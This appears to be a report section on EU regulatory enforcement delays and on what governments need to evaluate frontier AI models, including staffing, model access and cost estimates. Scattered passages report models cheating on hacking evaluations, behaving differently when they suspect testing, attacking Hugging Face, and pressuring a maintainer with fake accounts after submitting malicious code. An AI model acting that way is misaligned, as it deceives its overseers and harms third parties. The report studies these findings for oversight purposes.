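A Luxembourg court scrapped the CNPD's $854 million fine against Amazon because the case law had changed. In December 2023, two years after the CNPD's decision, the Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The CNPD now has to examine whether Amazon was negligent. Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reported that the Luxembourg court found the CNPD had not carried out its analysis properly.

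CNPD (2026) stresses that the court confirmed its main findings, including that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its advertising practices, and that Amazon had complied with the CNPD's order before the final hearing. The authority therefore changed the company's behaviour, but eight years after the complaint there is no fine, and in May 2026 the case was back with the CNPD. More staff or technical experts would probably not have saved the fine, because the legal test was still unsettled when the CNPD made its decision.

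### The Commission's first Digital Services Act fine

The European Commission itself enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, so these cases do not involve the lead authority, the objections or the referral to a board of national regulators. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025.

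| Case | Regulator | Start | Fine | Time to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and design | European Commission | December 2023 | December 2025, €120 million | 2 years |
| WhatsApp, information for users | Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021, €225 million | 2 years 9 months |
| Amazon, advertising | Luxembourg | May 2018 | July 2021, €746 million, since annulled | 3 years 2 months |
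| TikTok, data transfers to China | Ireland | September 2021 | April 2025, €530 million | 3 years 7 months |
| LinkedIn, advertising | Ireland | May 2018 | October 2024, €310 million | 6 years 5 months |

The Commission was faster than the national authorities, but only nine months faster than Ireland in the WhatsApp case. Without Ireland's dispute with the other authorities, which took about eight months, the two would have taken about the same time. The start dates are also not quite comparable. The table counts from the complaint for Amazon and LinkedIn, and from the formal opening of the case for the others. The Commission had sent questions to X two months before it opened its case.

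The X fine also covered only part of that case: the blue check marks the company sells, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Outsiders can examine much of this without special access. The Commission left its questions about illegal content and disinformation for later.

The Commission has finished cases much faster when the company conceded. In 2024 it closed a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, after 105 days because TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme in the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission accept similar commitments from model providers.

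However, central enforcement does not shorten appeals. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion under competition law. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024, 15 years after the Commission's decision.

### New deadlines from April 2027

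EU legislators have since adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border privacy cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, *Cross-border processing complaints*, 2025). It covers only cases that begin after that date, so the 53 cross-border inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025 will continue under the old rules. It does not cover domestic cases like the one in Tullamore (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*).

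The main change is a deadline for the inquiry. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision and can take up to 12 more in complex cases. Simpler cases have a limit of 12 months.

The regulation also deals with differences between national procedures, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* names as a cause of delay. All authorities will use the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). A shared electronic file will let the other authorities follow a case before they receive the draft, which should help them raise disagreements earlier.

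The deadline would have made a large difference to the LinkedIn case but might have made none to the WhatsApp case, because the DPC took 24 months to produce its draft there and the new limit for a complex case is 27 months. The regulation also does not change court appeals, and an authority with too few investigators could still meet the deadline by investigating less.

### Which delays could recur with AI

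The AI Office does not need to find a lead authority for a general-purpose model or settle objections from 26 other authorities. Based on the WhatsApp case, this might save it about eight months.

But the objections also strengthened enforcement, because other authorities used them to make Ireland multiply the WhatsApp fine and impose the largest GDPR fine so far. No national authority can make the AI Office impose or increase a fine, and neither can the European AI Board or the Scientific Panel. A government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but that would mean another long court case. The AI Act therefore offers weaker remedies than the GDPR if the Office is too lenient or too cautious towards a provider.

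The Office could also become a bottleneck, much as Ireland did, because it has only a few dozen specialists and a long inquiry into one company leaves fewer people for the rest. From 2027 a privacy authority will have at most 27 months to draft a decision in a new cross-border case, but the AI Act sets no deadline for the Office to finish investigating a model.

The AI Act has no lead authority for the smaller products that national authorities supervise, such as hiring tools. An authority can act against a tool sold in its country without waiting for the authority where the provider is based. Cases therefore don't queue at one country's authority, but several authorities may investigate the same tool.

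Litigation will almost certainly delay AI Act cases too. LinkedIn appealed against its fine in November 2024, and a year later the parties were still arguing in the Irish High Court about what kind of appeal the law allows and whether a company can bring new evidence. Meta asked to pause one of its appeals until the EU courts had dealt with WhatsApp's. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned this in May 2025. The first large fines under a new law tend to bring disputes over its basic terms, and there have been no such fines under the AI Act yet. Appeals against fines on model providers will at least go directly to the EU courts, which avoids the split between Irish and European proceedings that complicated the WhatsApp case.

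Courts can also suspend an order while they consider an appeal. The DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or stop them. TikTok argued that this would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the order, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. Such a delay would do more harm in a case about a frontier model. If a court suspended a restriction for a year, the company might replace the model before the court ruled.

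Technical difficulty explains little of the delay in the privacy cases. The WhatsApp case was about what the company told its users, and the Amazon and LinkedIn cases were mainly about the companies' legal basis for using people's data. More engineers would not have shortened these cases much, and hiring evaluators will not by itself make the AI Office work quickly.

However, a regulator that doesn't make technical checks can reach a wrong finding. Throughout the TikTok inquiry, the company told the DPC that its staff in China could view Europeans' data remotely but that it stored none of the data there. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, TikTok admitted that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, which it had discovered in February. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November, more than four years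 after the first inquiry began.

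## What evaluating a frontier model requires, and who has managed it

For years, Ireland's regulator relied on what TikTok told it about where the company stored its data. Checking a company's claims about a frontier model is harder than inspecting servers, and people disagree about how many specialists a regulator needs to do it.

A dozen good people could arguably do useful testing in almost any country. Inspect, the testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, has been free for anyone to use since April 2024, and researchers at Stanford University have published a set of hacking tasks. The computing for a serious test can cost less than one employee. The counterargument is that running a test is easier than judging whether to believe the result, which takes experience that very few public bodies have.

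### From a feared harm to a score

In December 2024, the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, published one of the most detailed public accounts of a government test (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The model is now obsolete, but evaluators still follow much the same steps. The times below are rough estimates for a team testing for one kind of harm for the first time.

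| Step | Skills | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Experts in the harm, someone who knows which decision the result will inform | None | Weeks |
| Build tasks | The same experts, software engineers | Little | Months, or days with public tasks |
| Obtain access | Lawyers, security engineers | Secure computers | Days if the company agrees, otherwise months |
| Draw out the best performance | Engineers who have worked with AI agents | Moderate | Weeks |
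| Run repeated trials | Software engineers | Most of the total | Days |
| Compare the results | Experts in the harm, a statistician | Enough to run older models | Days |
| Judge the uncertainty | A statistician, experts who can read the records | Little | Weeks |

For cyberattacks, the two institutes mainly tested whether o1 could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Attackers and the people who repair software both need this skill, so a high score alone does not mean a model will do more harm than good.

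The American team used Cybench, Stanford's set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. To solve one, the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The British team used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. Private tasks take longer to build, but a developer cannot have trained its model on them. The UK institute has since built practice networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

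A regulator can also share the work of building tasks. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risks developed in partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A model only produces text, so the evaluators had to write software that let o1 act. The software sent o1 the task and a list of tools, ran o1's command on an isolated computer, returned the result and repeated the cycle. At first o1 had trouble using the tools and formatting its commands. The staff tried o1 on some practice tasks, read the results, and changed the instructions and the software. They then ran the full set of tasks, fixed more faults and ran it again. Without this elicitation, o1 would have failed some tasks because of the software around it.

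The American team stopped each attempt after 100 messages. A limit like that could make today's models look much less capable than they are. In March 2026 the UK institute gave models up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

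AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take a person about four hours. An authority that copied an older test with a smaller token budget could therefore conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

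More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see if it works. This is useful for national authorities, because many of the products they supervise answer questions or score applications rather than work on one task for hours.

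### Why one good score is not enough

A model can fail a task once and solve it on the next try, so the American team gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. o1 solved 35% of the tasks on an average attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts. Which figure matters more depends on the harm. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked and try again, so the 45% is more relevant. A nurse who asks an AI medical assistant about a dose may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant.

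Someone also has to read the records of what the model did. Specialists from the American institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency reviewed records of the attempts by o1 and the older models. In a separate case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AISI analysed 6,390 such records. Refusals and faulty tool use, two of the problems it found, can make a model look less capable than it is, while cheating can make it look more capable. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

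The institutes compared o1 with several earlier models. On the American tasks, o1 solved 45% in ten attempts and the best earlier model solved 35%. On the British tasks for a "technical non-expert", however, o1 scored 79% and the best earlier model 90%, and at the next level of difficulty both scored 46%. An authority that had seen only one of the two sets of tasks might have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether o1 was an advance.

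Comparing models with people is harder. METR (2026) notes that evaluators have to use the same unit, such as dollars, to measure what the person and the AI agent spend. The two institutes spent much less on o1's attempts than a human specialist would have cost, so o1 might have done better on an equal budget.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. The institutes calculated the standard error of each score as s/√(N − 1), where s is the standard deviation of the results across tasks and N is the number of tasks. For a score of 45% on 40 tasks, this gives about 8 percentage points. The best earlier model's score has almost the same error, so if the two scores were independent, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, but reducing each score's standard error to 3 points would require building a set of about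 275 tasks.

The formula also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It does not cover the choice of software around the model, which the institutes acknowledged could change the results. Models also often suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which weakens the findings of even the best-staffed evaluators. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls for developers to quantify this effect.

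### What each level of access shows

An evaluator with ordinary access uses the product as a customer would. The Dutch data protection authority did this when it asked chatbots for voting advice. If the product gives dangerous instructions, the evaluator has proof of a problem. But a refusal could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a safeguard blocked the answer, and a persistent attacker might later get past that safeguard.

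To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If that version still cannot plan an attack after thorough elicitation, the model probably lacks the skill. If it can, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should try to defeat them in a separate test. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, so their results are evidence of what the model could do but little evidence of how dangerous the released product was.

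The deepest access includes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. An evaluator with the weights can run the model on its own computers, train it further to check for hidden abilities, and study what happens inside it. Internal records can also help explain behaviour. METR could explain why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave it the agents' unedited reasoning.

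Few small authorities could use the weights of a frontier model. They would need expensive hardware and researchers who can interpret the measurements, and they would have to protect one of the developer's most valuable secrets from thieves and foreign governments. A version of the model with fewer safeguards, running on the developer's computers, is enough for most tests of dangerous abilities.

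### What the Commission's rules allow

The Commission's rules on access to models, which it adopted on 20 July 2026, are final and in force. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that the access may include:

- an API and the provider's internal access
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using the model.

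The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, as long as this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It sets the deadline and can require a minimum speed, which matters because thousands of long attempts over a slow connection could take months. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Where necessary, the Commission can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's access, so that the provider does not learn the test questions.

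These powers go well beyond those the British and American institutes had when they evaluated o1 quickly, in a limited period before its release. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

If the Commission wants outside experts to do the evaluation, it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a selection procedure, but it has to find others through an open call or a tender. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

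Article 5 gives the Commission a separate emergency power to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The power applies when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The article does not require an evaluation first, so the AI Office could act on strong evidence from somebody else, such as METR or the UK institute, before testing the model itself.

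National authorities have none of these powers over models.

### A budget for a small authority

The computing cost of a test is the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each, times the cost of one attempt. At the UK institute's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests alongside the institute, paid close to $100 per attempt at some of its hardest challenges.

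Staff costs are less certain. Portugal's data protection authority spends about €80,000 a year per employee. The UK institute's budget is £66 million a year, according to AISI's *About*, or about £264,000 (€300,000) for each of the roughly 250 people it had in August 2025. That figure includes grants and computing, so it overstates the cost of a tester. The cost for a small authority probably lies between the two.

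Suppose Malta's authority is considering an output test of a medical assistant in a hospital and an evaluation of whether a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. The table uses an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro. The team sizes, the number of tasks and the five cents per answer are assumptions.

| | Medical assistant | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,000 questions | 100 hacking tasks |
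| Attempts at each | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per attempt | €0.05 | €10 |
| Total for computing | €1,500 | €40,000 |
| Staff | 3 people for 2 months | 10 people for a year |
| Total for staff | €40,000 to €150,000 | €800,000 to €3 million |
| Doctors to check answers | €10,000 for 100 hours | None |
| Total | about €50,000 to €160,000 | about €840,000 to €3 million |

The frontier model needs 40 attempts per task because the team tests it ten times with the safeguards on and ten times with them off, then repeats all 20 attempts after fixing the faults found in the first round.

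The evaluation costs between 15 and 20 times as much as the output test, and staff account for at least 95% of the evaluation's cost. The output test would cost between 2% and 6% of what the Portuguese authority spent in total in 2025. The evaluation would cost a third of the authority's spending at the lower estimate and more than all of it at the higher one. A team could reuse its tasks on the next model, so later evaluations would cost less, but Malta would still have to employ the team.

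The budget also leaves out the cost of a safe place to test. In July 2026, models took unauthorised action against real people during the UK institute's own hacking tests. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, and the institute has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models. If this can happen at an institute with more than 100 technical staff, a small authority without its own security engineers should not run such tests.

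### Cheaper AI and longer tasks

Small authorities could cut their computing costs by waiting for prices to fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the €40,000 computing cost in the table would fall to about €3,000 in a year.

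But an evaluator doesn't get that saving, because it has to test the expensive new model and can't switch to a cheaper one of equal ability. Each new model can also do longer tasks. The UK institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold a year. It also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task would take a person. To keep up, an evaluator would need roughly three and a half to six times as many tokens per attempt each year.

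Computing is a small expense in the budget above only because the tasks are short. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. At €60 per 50 million tokens, the top of the UK institute's range, a billion tokens cost €1,200. Running 20 week-long tasks 40 times each, with a billion tokens per attempt, would then cost €960,000, more than the lower estimate for staff.

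Evaluators have some ways to cut costs. The UK institute has released optstop, a free tool that repeats a test only until the result is precise or stable enough. The institute is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

Falling prices are more useful for output testing. An authority can use a cheap model to grade thousands of answers from an AI medical assistant and pay a doctor to check a sample of the grades. It also does not have to pay for ever longer attempts when testing a product that answers questions.

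### How much of the work AI agents can do

If staff are the largest expense, regulators could save money by letting AI agents do the engineering. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then. By mid-2026, with 50 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 14 hours.

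An agent of that standard can probably write most of the software for an output test in a day, including the program that sends the questions and the page that displays the results. Evaluators already use models in their work. The UK institute's engineers had frontier models look for configuration mistakes in its research platform, and METR used a model to read more transcripts than three people could manage.

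The limits have more to do with whether the agents can be trusted than with their skill. METR's model made errors that took time to find. Agents that cheat when they take a test may also cut corners when they build one, and a test with a hidden fault can produce a plausible score. It is also awkward to ask a company's model to help judge whether that company's models are safe. Using a competitor's model, or an open one that the authority runs itself, would help.

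If agents did half the work, the frontier evaluation would need five staff, at a cost of between €400,000 and €1.5 million. A medium-sized authority might be able to afford that, but all five would have to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and such people are the hardest to hire. Agents could make a bigger difference to output testing, because an inspector and a doctor who understand the product could manage with much less help from engineers.

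### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK institute has published more evaluations of frontier models than any other government body in this report. In February 2024 it reported that it had taken on 23 researchers since October and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had published results on cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards.

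It now has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Its main results this year concern hacking. In April it found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

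Another result matters more for small countries. In July the institute estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a Latvian team with the hardware and a safe place to run the models could practise on systems only about half a year behind the frontier without asking a company for permission.

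The institute is a research organisation inside the government, not a regulator, and it needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In the same speech, Narayan said that Britain's first factory inspectorate, in 1833, had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Unlike the institute, those inspectors had the power to enforce a law.

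On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This could greatly help an authority in Malta or Latvia, although the announcement included no terms.

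Voluntary access has worked well so far because both sides gain from it. The companies get their models tested by specialists who have government knowledge of security threats, and the institute sees the models early. But a company that expects a bad result can delay or refuse access. The institute also does not claim that its own science is complete. In a letter published the same day, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

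### The American centre

The American counterpart has been renamed twice in two years, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the UK institute's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 30 people.

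The centre has still done credible work. It ran its half of the o1 test with help from the security agencies, and in July 2026 it found with the UK institute that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. These results are encouraging for small teams, but few governments can ask the National Security Agency to read their transcripts.

The centre's recent troubles have more to do with politics than with skill. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes, while others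 think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

Companies cooperate with the centre voluntarily. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In June a US House committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to close or neglect, but would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models.

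### Singapore

Singapore has about six million people. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the government gave the role of AI Safety Institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, rather than creating a new body, and the centre works in partnership with IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator. The researchers therefore work with a regulator that knows the local market, and the regulator does not have to employ all the specialists itself.

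Its clearest contribution has been to joint tests, such as the International Network's exercise in ten languages. That exercise used openly available models, so the participants did not need a developer's permission. This is valuable work for a small country, but it is some way from evaluating an unreleased frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The institute does scientific work and does not enforce rules against companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI*, the government has said it will "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models. Those safeguards could later include legal duties.

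### The smallest team for each check

None of these three bodies can legally force a company to hand over a frontier model. The AI Office can, but it has not publicly used that power. Its safety unit has about 40 people and is larger than the research team the UK institute had when it started testing in early 2024, so a shortage of staff does not fully explain why. The comparison slightly overstates the AI Office's capacity, because the models of 2024 were much easier to test and the British team had no legal cases to prepare. Even so, a unit of this size should be able to evaluate one model for one kind of harm, particularly with contractors to supply the tests.

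The evidence on team sizes is thin, and some of the teams below had help that a national authority would lack.

| Kind of check | Smallest team that has credibly done it | Important conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Document review, including internal records | Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, in six days at OpenAI | OpenAI agreed the questions and supplied the records; an AI model helped to read them |
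| Output testing | The Dutch data protection authority; it has not published the size of the team, but three people should be enough | Needs local knowledge, and experts to judge the answers |
| Model evaluation of openly available models | Singapore's institute, jointly with other countries; team size not published | Partners shared the work of testing and checking translations |
| Model evaluation of an unreleased frontier model | The UK institute in early 2024, with 23 new researchers in addition to its earlier staff | Companies gave access voluntarily; today's models need longer tests and stronger isolation |
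| Audit of a frontier developer against a full public standard | No public example yet | The deadline for minimum standards under the White House Accord has not yet passed |
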